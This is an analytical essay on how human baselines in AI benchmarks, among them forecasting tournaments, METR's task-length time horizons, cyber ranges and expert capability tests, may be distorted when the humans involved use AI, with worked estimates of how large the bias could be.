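A more serious objection is that AI systems may copy the prediction-market prices they are shown. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. A model that repeats the market's price is passing on the judgement of the traders, most of whom may be human, so its score is weak evidence of its own ability to forecast.

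In the 2024 results, access to the market price improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on market questions from 0.133 to 0.107 and left its dataset score unchanged. The gap between the model and the superforecasters was 0.026 with the price and 0.040 without it. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Stewart argued that projections of AI parity rely on this kind of help. He wanted an AI system that could forecast any question he thought of, and such questions usually have no market.

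The human forecasters could also see market forecasts. A screenshot of the public survey shows a question about global temperatures with the market's last value, 75.66%, and a link to the live market below it. Copying the market's forecast on the due date would have scored 0.073 on market questions (last row of the table), compared with 0.074 for the superforecasters. No model among the top 50 entries did better than 0.095. The superforecasters therefore did no better than the market on these questions, and some of them may have looked up its forecasts.

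The way the benchmark scored unresolved questions also favoured forecasters, human or AI, who copied the market or otherwise came close to its forecast. While a market question was still open, Karger and colleagues scored each forecast by its squared distance from the market's current forecast. If the price stayed at 70%, a forecaster who copied it scored a perfect zero. Even if 70% were exactly the right probability, the same forecast's expected Brier score once the question resolved would be 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21.

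*The copier line*, an online analysis of ForecastBench's market scores, appears to test whether forecasters beat someone who merely repeats the price supplied with each question. It reports p-values of 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for superforecasters, and finds no other result nearly as strong. If that is the comparison, the result is evidence that Cassi's system does more than copy the price it is given. But that price is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, and Cassi's system searches for current information, so it could beat the old price by finding a newer one. Superforecasters could do the same. A better test would compare each forecast with the market price when the forecaster submitted it.

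Prediction markets and forecasting websites are also less purely human baselines than they used to be. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a developer at the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. It adds that another company, FutureSearch, had earned 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, relays similar claims from startup founders. The founders' accounts are hard to verify, and successful founders are the most likely to talk, but the accounts do show that AI systems are trading.

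A trader's influence on a market price depends on how much money they bet, so a few well-funded AI systems could move it more than many people. When these systems correct a mispriced question, the market becomes more accurate and harder to beat. This makes an AI system's lead over the market smaller than its lead over people, and a system that only matches the market may already be better than the people in it. Showing a model the price has the opposite effect, because it raises the model's score with information that came partly from people. A comparison with the market can't show whether AI forecasts are better or worse than human ones unless the size of both effects is known.

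Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its written reasoning for one meeting, relied heavily on market-based trackers. For the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% before it caught up. The Fed cut rates. But a forecast of 92% would have had a squared error of 0.0064 and a forecast of 100% an error of zero, so this one decision is very little evidence of who forecasts better. Good Judgment also chose which meetings to highlight.

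### Professionals against bots

A live tournament avoids the problem of old human scores. Metaculus (2026) says its continuously updated benchmark, FutureEval, has two human baselines, one from its community's predictions and one from those of Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for accuracy and clear reasoning. In February 2026, it projected that AI systems could overtake the community by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027.

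Each season, Metaculus picks the ten best bots using questions that the Pros do not answer, so that it doesn't select bots that were merely lucky on the questions both groups answer. It then compares the ten bots' combined forecast with the Pros' combined forecast. The head-to-head score on a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the outcome that occurred. If the bots said 70% and the Pros 80% for an event that happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. Zero means equal accuracy. The last column of the table converts each average score back into a ratio of probabilities, which is only approximate for questions with numerical answers.

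| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% lower |

Ten Pros answered 99 scored questions in spring 2026, and their narrow lead over the bots could easily be due to chance (p = 0.247). They beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots showed no clear sign of gaining on the Pros in the first four seasons. Metaculus did not compare the two groups in the second half of 2025, so the table does not show whether the gap narrowed gradually or suddenly.

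The tournament hid each side's forecasts from the other, so neither could copy the other directly. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus does not say in its description of the Pro tournament whether Pros could use AI. They worked online in their own time, and at least one successful bot was free for anyone to download and run. That bot finished 11th among the bots and was part of the team that competed against the Pros.

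Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with Preseen, says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. It also says that an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take the forecaster a week. Good Judgment says that it uses AI across its work, from writing questions to writing reports, and always keeps people involved in client work. Both sources have a commercial interest, and neither says how many forecasters use AI or how much it changes their predictions. They give no estimate of c for the Metaculus Pros, but they are a reason not to treat the Pro score as unaided.

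Suppose that AI help improved the Pros' combined forecasts by 5 points, which means they put about 5% more probability on what actually happened. Without that help, the bots would have led by 3.75 points instead of trailing by 1.25. If the interval moved with the score, it would run from 0.13 to 7.37 and exclude zero. Faster research could produce an improvement this small, so AI help could have turned a significant win for the bots into a statistical tie.

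The width of the published intervals and the number of questions imply that the standard deviation of the head-to-head score across questions fell from about 42 points in Q2 2025 to 18 in spring 2026. The bots' forecasts had moved closer to the Pros' on typical questions, as well as on average. This is another hint, though an ambiguous one, that Pros may have started to consult the same kinds of models that the bots run on. The forecasts could also have converged because the bots improved, or because the spring questions were easier and both teams were confident and right.

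When Metaculus ranked the forecasters individually on the 99 questions, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot, yet the Pro and bot teams scored almost the same. Combining forecasts presumably helped the bots more than the Pros, possibly because the Pros had already read one another's predictions and so had fewer independent errors left to cancel out. Widespread use of similar chatbots would also make forecasters' errors less independent.

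People and AI systems also compete in open contests. Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, among hundreds of entrants. The 2025 contest run by Astral Codex Ten and Metaculus had 2,975 participants, mostly human. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* reports that the two best bots came 9th and 11th.

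These placings are weaker evidence than the Pro comparison. Telling the Future calls recent tournament successes closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests. A contest with hundreds of entrants rewards luck as well as skill, and the more AI systems enter, the more likely one of them is to be lucky. Nobody knows how much AI the leading human entrants used, so some of them may have beaten most of the bots with AI help.

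### What an assistant does to a forecaster

The best evidence on how AI changes people's forecasts is still *AI-Augmented Predictions*, a GPT-4 experiment by Schoenegger, Park, Karger and Tetlock. When one extreme question was excluded, even the assistant told to be overconfident reduced forecasters' average individual error by 30%.

If 30% of a human baseline group had used that assistant, the average individual error would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.47 = 0.61. An AI system that scored 0.61 would then appear only to match the group, although its error would be 9% lower than the group's average without the assistant.

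But forecasting baselines are usually group medians, and on the same questions the overconfident assistant worsened the crowd's median while the better assistant improved it. Whether AI contamination makes a forecasting tournament's human baseline too strong or too weak therefore depends on which model the forecasters consult, how many consult the same one, and how much it helps each of them.

The experiment is also a limited guide to the Pros. Most participants were not elite forecasters, and a good assistant helps more when its user knows little about the question. The assistants were versions of GPT-4, which is far behind the models that bots now use. Most importantly, participants who had an assistant were told that they could use it, so the experiment does not show how people use AI when nobody is monitoring them.

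### Frozen or live

The frozen 2024 baseline and the live Pro baseline have different weaknesses. Superforecasters made their 2024 predictions when the best models were clearly worse than they were, so AI help can't have raised their score much. Their score is therefore a reasonable estimate of unaided skill as of July 2024. But every comparison with a new system depends on an estimate of how well the same people would have done on questions they never saw.

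The Metaculus Pros answer the same questions as the bots, at nearly the same time, so their score needs no extrapolation. But it is unclear what that score measures. If the Pros use AI, it reflects both their own skill and the tools they had that season, and it will rise as the tools improve. This could make the baseline impossible to beat by much, because a Pro who can run a strong bot can match it by copying its answers and beat it by correcting its mistakes. A bot that was better than unaided Pros would then appear only to match them. The projected date of mid-2027 for passing the Pros makes sense only if their tools stay much the same or they use them badly.

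Claims that AI has caught up with human forecasters tend to combine two kinds of evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* states that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup as examples. The ForecastBench result compares today's systems with people from 2024, while the Cup compares them with today's people, who may be using AI. Both are consistent with AI having passed unaided forecasters, but neither compares current systems with current people working without AI on the same questions. The post adds that experts consulted for it still think AI is worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, which ask what would follow if some other event happened.

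A new human baseline could supply the missing comparison. In its July announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute said it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions, but did not say whether participants would be allowed to use AI. Good Judgment expects that the results of another round like the last one would also become outdated, and proposes a continuing competition in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on an open dashboard. That would keep the baseline current, but AI could still influence the human forecasts, since participants could consult chatbots and read the AI systems' forecasts.

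The next round needs a rule on whether superforecasters may use AI. Allowing it would produce an AI-assisted baseline, while banning it would produce an unaided baseline only if they comply for nine days at home, where nobody can check. The best design would randomly assign each superforecaster to work with or without AI on the same questions. This would give the institute both baselines and an estimate of how much AI adds to expert forecasting.

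That design is expensive. In 2024, 39 superforecasters gave about eight answers per question, so splitting them into two groups would leave about four in each. Keeping eight answers per question in each group would take about 78 superforecasters or half as many questions. The researchers left out one kind of question in 2024 because expert forecasts cost so much. They might also find, as METR did, that some of the best people refuse to work without AI.

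Separating human forecasts from AI forecasts is likely to get harder in public contests too. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* invites AI agents to compete for prizes and says Metaculus will post its own AI forecasts on every question. Even if Metaculus excludes bots from the human crowd's median, human participants will be able to read an AI forecast before making their own.

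## Task duration: how long people take without AI

The best-known completion-time baselines come from METR, which uses them to measure how long a task an AI system can handle. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, estimated a horizon of 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the people METR timed had help from a chatbot and finished sooner, the estimates of task length are too low, and so are the time horizons based on them.

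### From working times to a horizon

METR has people attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It averages the logarithms of the times and converts the result back, so the mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. This suits task times because people's times tend to differ by multiples, with one person taking three times as long as another.

The AI system then attempts the same tasks, typically eight times each, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to human time:

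probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. With a horizon of four hours and β = 1, the curve predicts success on 67% of attempts at two-hour tasks and 33% at eight-hour tasks. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of one hour.

A four-hour horizon measures how hard the work is, not how long the system runs. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

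### Who METR timed

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, supplied 97 that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Another 66, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take only seconds, and METR's staff did those. The other seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems.

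The contractors who attempted the HCAST tasks were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR barred AI tools, recorded screens and audio, and reviewed the recordings for cheating. It paid a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other contractors. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460 and discarded the rest, including failures and attempts that used banned AI tools.

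These checks are much stricter than those in the crowd-work studies, but a screen recording does not show a phone on the desk, and the speed bonus gave contractors a reason to use one. In METR's early-2025 trial of programmers, reviewers found AI use in about 6% of the recordings of no-AI tasks, which gives a rough idea of how much to expect. The HCAST reviewers removed what they found, so the share they missed was probably smaller.

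Discarding failed attempts also makes the time estimates too short if the people who would have needed longest give up. The longer tasks often had success rates below 50%, and Kwa and colleagues expect their ratings for those tasks to be underestimates. But METR's pay scheme also rewarded contractors for giving up early and moving on to tasks where they could earn money more easily, so some failures are weak evidence of difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) lengthened the time ratings of tasks that people often failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

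### How much AI use shortens the horizon

The score-based formula for contamination averages scores directly, but a geometric mean averages logarithms. Let c be the share of successful attempts in which the person used AI, and s the fraction of the usual time that those attempts took. The average logarithm changes by c × ln s, so

recorded time = true time × s^c

If 30% of attempts used AI and took half as long, the geometric mean of the recorded times is 0.5^0.3, or 0.81, of the true value. If this happens equally on every task, each task time t in the curve shrinks by 19%. The curve then fits equally well with a horizon h that is also 19% smaller, so a true horizon of 10 hours is estimated as 8.1 hours.

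| Share of successful attempts using AI | Horizon if AI halves the time | Horizon if AI cuts the time to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 6% | 9.6 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 15% | 9.0 hours | 8.1 hours |
| 30% | 8.1 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 50% | 7.1 hours | 5.0 hours |

A bias that changes every horizon by the same proportion does not affect the doubling time. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date, so multiplying every horizon by 0.81 lowers the line without changing its slope. With a doubling time of four months, a 19% reduction equals about five weeks of progress.

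The trend changes only if the bias grows with task length, and there is reason to expect that. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on short tasks, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A chatbot saves little of that time. If such overhead takes up half of a ten-minute task and AI halves the rest, the person still needs 75% of the usual time, and at c = 0.3 the recorded time falls by only 8%.

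AI also helps people finish long tasks they would otherwise fail, and METR counts only successful attempts. Suppose 30% of the people attempting a long task secretly use AI and 80% of them succeed, compared with 40% of the others. AI users then make up 0.24 / 0.52, or 46%, of the successful attempts. If they take half as long, the geometric mean time for a task that takes 10 hours without AI would be 7.3 hours, compared with 8.1 if both groups were equally likely to succeed.

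If c rose steadily with task length, the measured trend would still change little. Suppose nobody uses AI on one-minute tasks, c rises by five percentage points with each doubling of task length, and AI always halves the time. After ten doublings, c is 50% and a 17-hour task is recorded as taking 12 hours. Each true doubling of the horizon then appears as 0.95 of a doubling, so a doubling time of 4 months would be measured as 4.2 months.

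The distortion is larger if it is concentrated in newly added tasks. METR usually times a task once and reuses the result for every model, so heavier AI use among contractors in 2026 would not change the ratings from 2024. But the new tasks are mostly long ones, which only the newest models can do. If the old tasks have accurate times, but half of the attempts on the new ones used AI and took a quarter as long, the new tasks would appear to be half their true length. A horizon that grew from 8 to 64 hours in a year would then seem to reach only 32, and the apparent doubling time would be six months instead of four.

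ErnestScribbler tested several ways of handling errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each, while the horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias without more data from METR: stronger contractors may have taken the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. AI use that rises with difficulty would have the same effect and be just as hard to detect in the published times.

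Changing the tasks has already shifted the estimated trend by more than the steady bias in the example does. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite to 228 tasks and changed or removed some existing ones. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with broadly the same models in both calculations.

### Almost no measured times for long tasks

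Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. The other 26 ratings are estimates. METR does not identify the five, but they are probably the RE-Bench tasks, since the suite contains exactly five of those, all rated at eight hours.

People who did the RE-Bench tasks could use AI. They also had a fixed limit of eight hours and were told to get the best score they could. METR therefore rates every task at eight hours, and a model must reach the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. If the match is right, METR has no measurement of how long unaided people take on any task at the top of the suite.

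AI help on RE-Bench raises the pass mark rather than shortening the time. Suppose people would average 0.6 unaided and 0.8 with AI, and half of them used it. The average, and so the pass mark, would be 0.7, and a model that scored 0.65 would fail a task that it would have passed against unaided people. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that AI access may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench. The same bias applies when researchers use RE-Bench to compare experts with AI agents given the same number of hours. Because the experts' baseline is AI-assisted, an agent that only ties with them may be well ahead of what they could do alone.

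These few tasks greatly affect a strong model's horizon. In March 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 without the publicly available tasks, which include all five from RE-Bench. The horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because the RE-Bench tasks were removed. On four of those tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

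Lowering the pass mark would change little for a model that nearly always passes. The eight-hour rating is the larger problem, because if unaided experts would need 12 hours to reach the same mark, the model is completing 12-hour tasks that are rated as eight-hour ones.

### Estimated times against measured ones

When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a METR researcher estimates how long it would take, sometimes with an expert's advice. This avoids the most obvious form of contamination, a participant secretly using a chatbot, but AI use could still affect the estimate. Some estimates draw on test runs that did not follow the strict rules for timed attempts, or on the measured times of similar tasks, and both could include AI help. An expert who is used to working with a coding assistant may also assume its use when estimating how long a task takes.

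People often misjudge how long work takes, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. For its own tasks, METR compared estimates with times people later recorded, and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. A single measured attempt is not much more accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of three. Averaging the times of more people reduces the error, and with four successful attempts, 80% of averages would fall within a factor of about 1.6.

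Random errors in estimates of task length should partly cancel across a large suite, but not among the tasks rated longest. Some of those tasks are there because someone overestimated them, so the longest ratings tend to be too high. METR tried capping every task at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. It also tried adding more noise to the data and extrapolating backwards to a noiseless result, which lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. METR considers the size of this correction very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

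Errors in the estimated times therefore raise the highest horizons, while AI use by timed workers lowers them. At c = 0.3 with times halved, contamination lowers horizons by 19%, less than METR's noise correction for Opus 4.6. Most of the long tasks have estimated times, so contamination of the measured times affects only part of the top of the curve.

Who does the task can affect the measured time more than either error. On a handful of real issues in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR's times represent a skilled newcomer, and no plausible amount of secret AI use would offset a difference that large.

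Other researchers estimate human times without timing anyone. *WeirdML time horizons*, a LessWrong post, applies METR's method to a machine-learning benchmark, using language models to estimate how long a median AI researcher would need without AI. That definition is clearer than METR's mixture of rules, but nobody has checked the estimates by timing people under those conditions. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates a task's difficulty from how well AI models do on it, then converts the difficulty into human time. The conversion is based on how long people took to complete past tasks, so any AI help that affected those times also affects the predictions.

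The conversion may also be unreliable for some task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a method that infers human time from AI performance would have little basis for distinguishing a 5-minute task from a 20-minute one.

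Researchers can still collect new times for short tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) studied how models do when they must answer without writing out their reasoning. Its researchers recruited people through their professional networks and recorded 733 attempts at problems from 12 benchmark families. They used only the 495 correct attempts, as METR does, but took an ordinary average of the times when several people solved the same problem. An ordinary average is slightly less sensitive to AI use than a geometric mean. If AI lets 30% of people finish in half the time, the ordinary average falls by 15% and the geometric mean by 19%.

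### Cyber ranges and hacking contests

Tests of AI hacking ability also use human times. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete its 32-step cyber range, a simulated network for an AI system to attack. If that estimate is as uncertain as METR's, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 5 to 80 hours. The number of steps a model completes is more reliable because it does not depend on the estimate. The estimate matters only for claims about how much human work the model can do.

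Other benchmarks take their times from capture-the-flag contests, in which teams race to find hidden pieces of text by breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. Cybench, for example, rates each task's difficulty by how long the first team took to solve it. This costs little, and the competitors are skilled and motivated. But entrants in recent contests can use AI, and the organisers record when a team submitted its answer but not how it found it.

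A first-solve time is much more sensitive to AI use than an average, because a single fast team sets it. Suppose five equally good teams would each solve a challenge in four hours, and each has a 30% chance of using AI that halves the time. The chance that at least one team uses it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and the first-solve time would then be two hours. The geometric mean of the five times would typically fall only to about 3.2 hours. If a team hands the challenge to an AI agent, the time recorded as human is actually the agent's.

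Researchers could limit themselves to times from contests held before late 2022, when entrants had no chatbots. But people have since published solutions to those challenges, and a model may have seen them in training. A model is less likely to have seen solutions to challenges from recent contests, but the times are less trustworthy because entrants may have used AI.

### Longer tasks

METR's suite now has too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

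METR said in early 2026 that it needed to build much longer tasks. In November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. In one of the open-ended tests, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

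Timing people on such long tasks would be expensive. If half of all attempts succeed, getting five successful times for a 40-hour task takes ten attempts, or 400 hours of work. At the $150 an hour that METR paid programmers in 2025, that comes to $60,000 for one task. Six tasks would need 2,400 hours, nearly as much as the 2,529 hours of human work behind the entire original suite. METR would also have to find experts willing to spend a week without AI, and its second trial of programmers suggests that would be hard.

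METR used an alternative to timing people for a separate measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

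METR calls the figure very uncertain. The agreement between the two methods is weak support for it, since a model may estimate effort much as its users describe it. The improvements date from May 2024 onwards, when contributors could already use coding assistants. If they did, the 16 hours measures how long people took with AI. Unaided people would then have taken longer and cost more, so AI systems would remain cheaper at larger budgets than METR's estimates of $0 to $3,300.

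## Expert scores on capability tests

Claims that AI has reached expert level in medicine, research engineering or office work depend on comparing its scores with those of people who took the same test. Some researchers ban these people from using AI, some allow it, and some publish human scores without saying whether AI was allowed.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study of medical diagnosis, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) told physicians not to use search engines or chatbots. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) let machine-learning researchers use ChatGPT while they rebuilt published experiments. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes an Anthropic hiring test on which applicants could use AI tools. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared models with professionals from 44 occupations and called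 the experts "unaided", but they give no rule on AI use in their account of recruitment, task writing and review. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, researchers tested members of the public in a supervised centre. The table also includes HCAST and RE-Bench, METR's two sources of long tasks.

| Test | People | Tools and rule on AI | Enforcement | Human result | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
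| Nori and colleagues, hard diagnosis cases | 21 generalist physicians | AI, search engines and online sources banned | Instruction only | 19.9% correct | 85.5% (Microsoft's MAI-DxO, 2025) |
| METR, HCAST | Contractors with about five years' experience | AI banned | Reviewed screen and audio recordings | Times from one minute to about 30 hours | 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's full suite (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) |
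| Starace and colleagues, PaperBench | 8 people with or taking machine-learning PhDs | Web and AI allowed; sites holding the answers banned | Timesheets for hours worked | 41.4% on three papers | 26.6% on the same papers (o1, 2025) |
| METR, RE-Bench | Machine-learning experts | AI allowed | Eight-hour limit | Average score, used as the pass mark | Passed 86–100% of attempts on four of five tasks (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) |
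| Hume, Anthropic hiring test | Over 1,000 applicants | AI allowed | None needed | Best scores within two hours | Matched the best (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, GDPval | Professionals averaging 14 years' experience | No stated rule | None stated | Experts' own work is the reference | Won or tied 47.6% of comparisons (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) |
| *ARC-AGI-3* | Members of the public, ten per game | No external tools; no stated rule on AI | Supervised test centre | Set as 100% | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

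### Physicians without search engines

Nori and colleagues built their test from 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before naming a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers each request and makes up a plausible result if the file has none. A second model grades the diagnosis.

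The 21 physicians, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, had a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 most recent cases through the same text interface as the AI systems, with no time limit, and spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case. They got 19.9% right, and the best physician got 41%. OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% by itself, and the most accurate form of MAI-DxO, which has a model play a panel of five doctors, got 85.5%. The AI percentages cover all 304 cases. The AI systems tended to do better on the 56 cases that the physicians saw, so the gap on those cases is probably wider.

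Nori and colleagues did not let the physicians use any online source, because the journal's cases are online, where a search could have turned up the answer, and because some search engines show AI summaries. They wanted to measure what the physicians could do themselves, without indirectly measuring the chatbots.

The physicians were told not to use AI, but the paper describes no monitoring. GPT-4o alone diagnosed 49.3% of cases correctly. If diagnoses copied from an AI were equally accurate, at most 40% of the physicians' diagnoses could have been copied, and only if they got every other case wrong. Any such copying would have raised the physicians' score, so the AI's lead over unaided generalists would be larger than reported.

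The stronger objection is to the ban itself. Nori and colleagues concede that real physicians consult colleagues, textbooks, guidelines and chatbots, and that generalists refer hard cases to specialists. The 19.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often such patients would get the right diagnosis in practice. They also ask whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or a hospital team. MAI-DxO simulates a team, while each physician worked alone.

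The ban was broader than needed to keep the answers hidden. Starace and colleagues faced the same problem because the original code for the papers in their test was online, so they banned a list of websites for each paper. A similar list would have let the physicians use textbooks and drug references. It would not have stopped chatbots from revealing answers, since they can search the web and may have seen older cases in training.

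### Engineers who could use Claude

Since early 2024, Anthropic's performance engineering team has asked applicants to speed up code for a simulated computer chip, and more than 1,000 have completed the test. Hume, who designed the test, says that one that separates strong from weak applicants today may be trivial for the next model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants*, earlier Claude models outscored more than half of the applicants, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best of them within the two-hour limit. Anthropic has revised the test three times, most recently by adding unusual constraints inspired by programming puzzles.

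Opus 4.5 tied with the best applicants, and only under a two-hour limit. The applicants could use AI, so their scores are an AI-assisted baseline. In one way this makes the result more impressive, because if AI helped them, Opus 4.5 must have scored higher than they could have alone.

The model's tie with the top applicants is hard to interpret without knowing how much those applicants used AI. If they were exceptional engineers who barely used it, the model has matched exceptional engineers. If they handed most of the work to an earlier Claude, the tie partly compares two versions of the same product. The tools also changed while Anthropic was collecting scores, so an applicant in early 2024 had a much weaker assistant than one in late 2025. Readers would need the date of each top score and a record of which tools the applicant used.

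Banning AI would not have solved Anthropic's problem, because nobody supervises a take-home test. Once a model can match the best applicants, anyone can submit its work.

### Researchers with ChatGPT, professionals with no stated rule

PaperBench asks an AI agent to rebuild the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a language model grades the result against a detailed rubric. For the human baseline, Starace and colleagues collected three attempts at each of four papers, assigning each participant to the papers that person felt most confident about. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued, for up to three more weeks of part-time work.

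On the three papers used for the main comparison, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. o1 led at first, but people were ahead after 24 hours. Starace and colleagues concluded that models did not yet outperform the human baseline. Participants could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which makes that conclusion easier to reach. If these tools added more than 14.8 points to the best attempts, o1 would have beaten the same people working alone. The study included no unaided attempts for comparison.

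Taking the best of three attempts also magnifies the effect of AI help. If each participant has a 30% chance of relying heavily on AI, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three will. If AI help is effective, the attempt that used the most of it is also the most likely to continue after the first week.

Agents have improved since then. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) describes an agent that scored 61.1% on one of the 20 papers, compared with 51.5% for the strongest similar agent using the same model. Both scores are higher than the human average of 41.4% over three papers, but they are not directly comparable with it because papers differ in difficulty.

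GDPval compares finished work, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. Other experts in the same occupation see the request and rank the unlabelled deliverables. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as approaching expert quality.

The tasks come from real work, so some of the human deliverables may have been written before chatbots existed, and others in offices where people use them every day. OpenAI's models also screened each submission and gave the experts feedback, which they could ignore. This probably affected the wording of the tasks more than the experts' work.

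GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, which is some evidence against wholesale copying from weak models. If a quarter of the human deliverables had been no better than GPT-4o's, it should have won about half of those comparisons, which would account for all its wins. The share of such deliverables was therefore probably below a quarter, or somewhat higher if graders often declared ties.

Skilled use of AI is harder to rule out and would matter more. Suppose that experts who used AI well produced 30% of the deliverables, and that Claude won or tied only 30% of its comparisons against them. To reach 47.6% overall, Claude would have had to win or tie 55% of its comparisons against the remaining, unaided experts.

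GDPval's estimates of time saved also depend on the human baseline. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that an expert tries the model once, spends 109 minutes reviewing the result, and does the job from scratch if the result is not good enough. With H as the expert's usual time, M as the model's time, R as the review time and w as the model's win rate, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes, w is 0.39 and H averages 404 minutes, so the expected time is about 360 minutes and the expert works 1.12 times as fast. The experts reported H themselves, and other experts checked it. If AI had cut the reporting experts' time by a fifth, their unaided time would average 505 minutes and the speedup would be 1.20.

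### Contest ratings and medals

Public contests offer a cheap human baseline because thousands of people have already competed and the results are online. But an AI system's contest score depends on how the other entrants perform, so it changes when they start using AI, even if the system stays the same.

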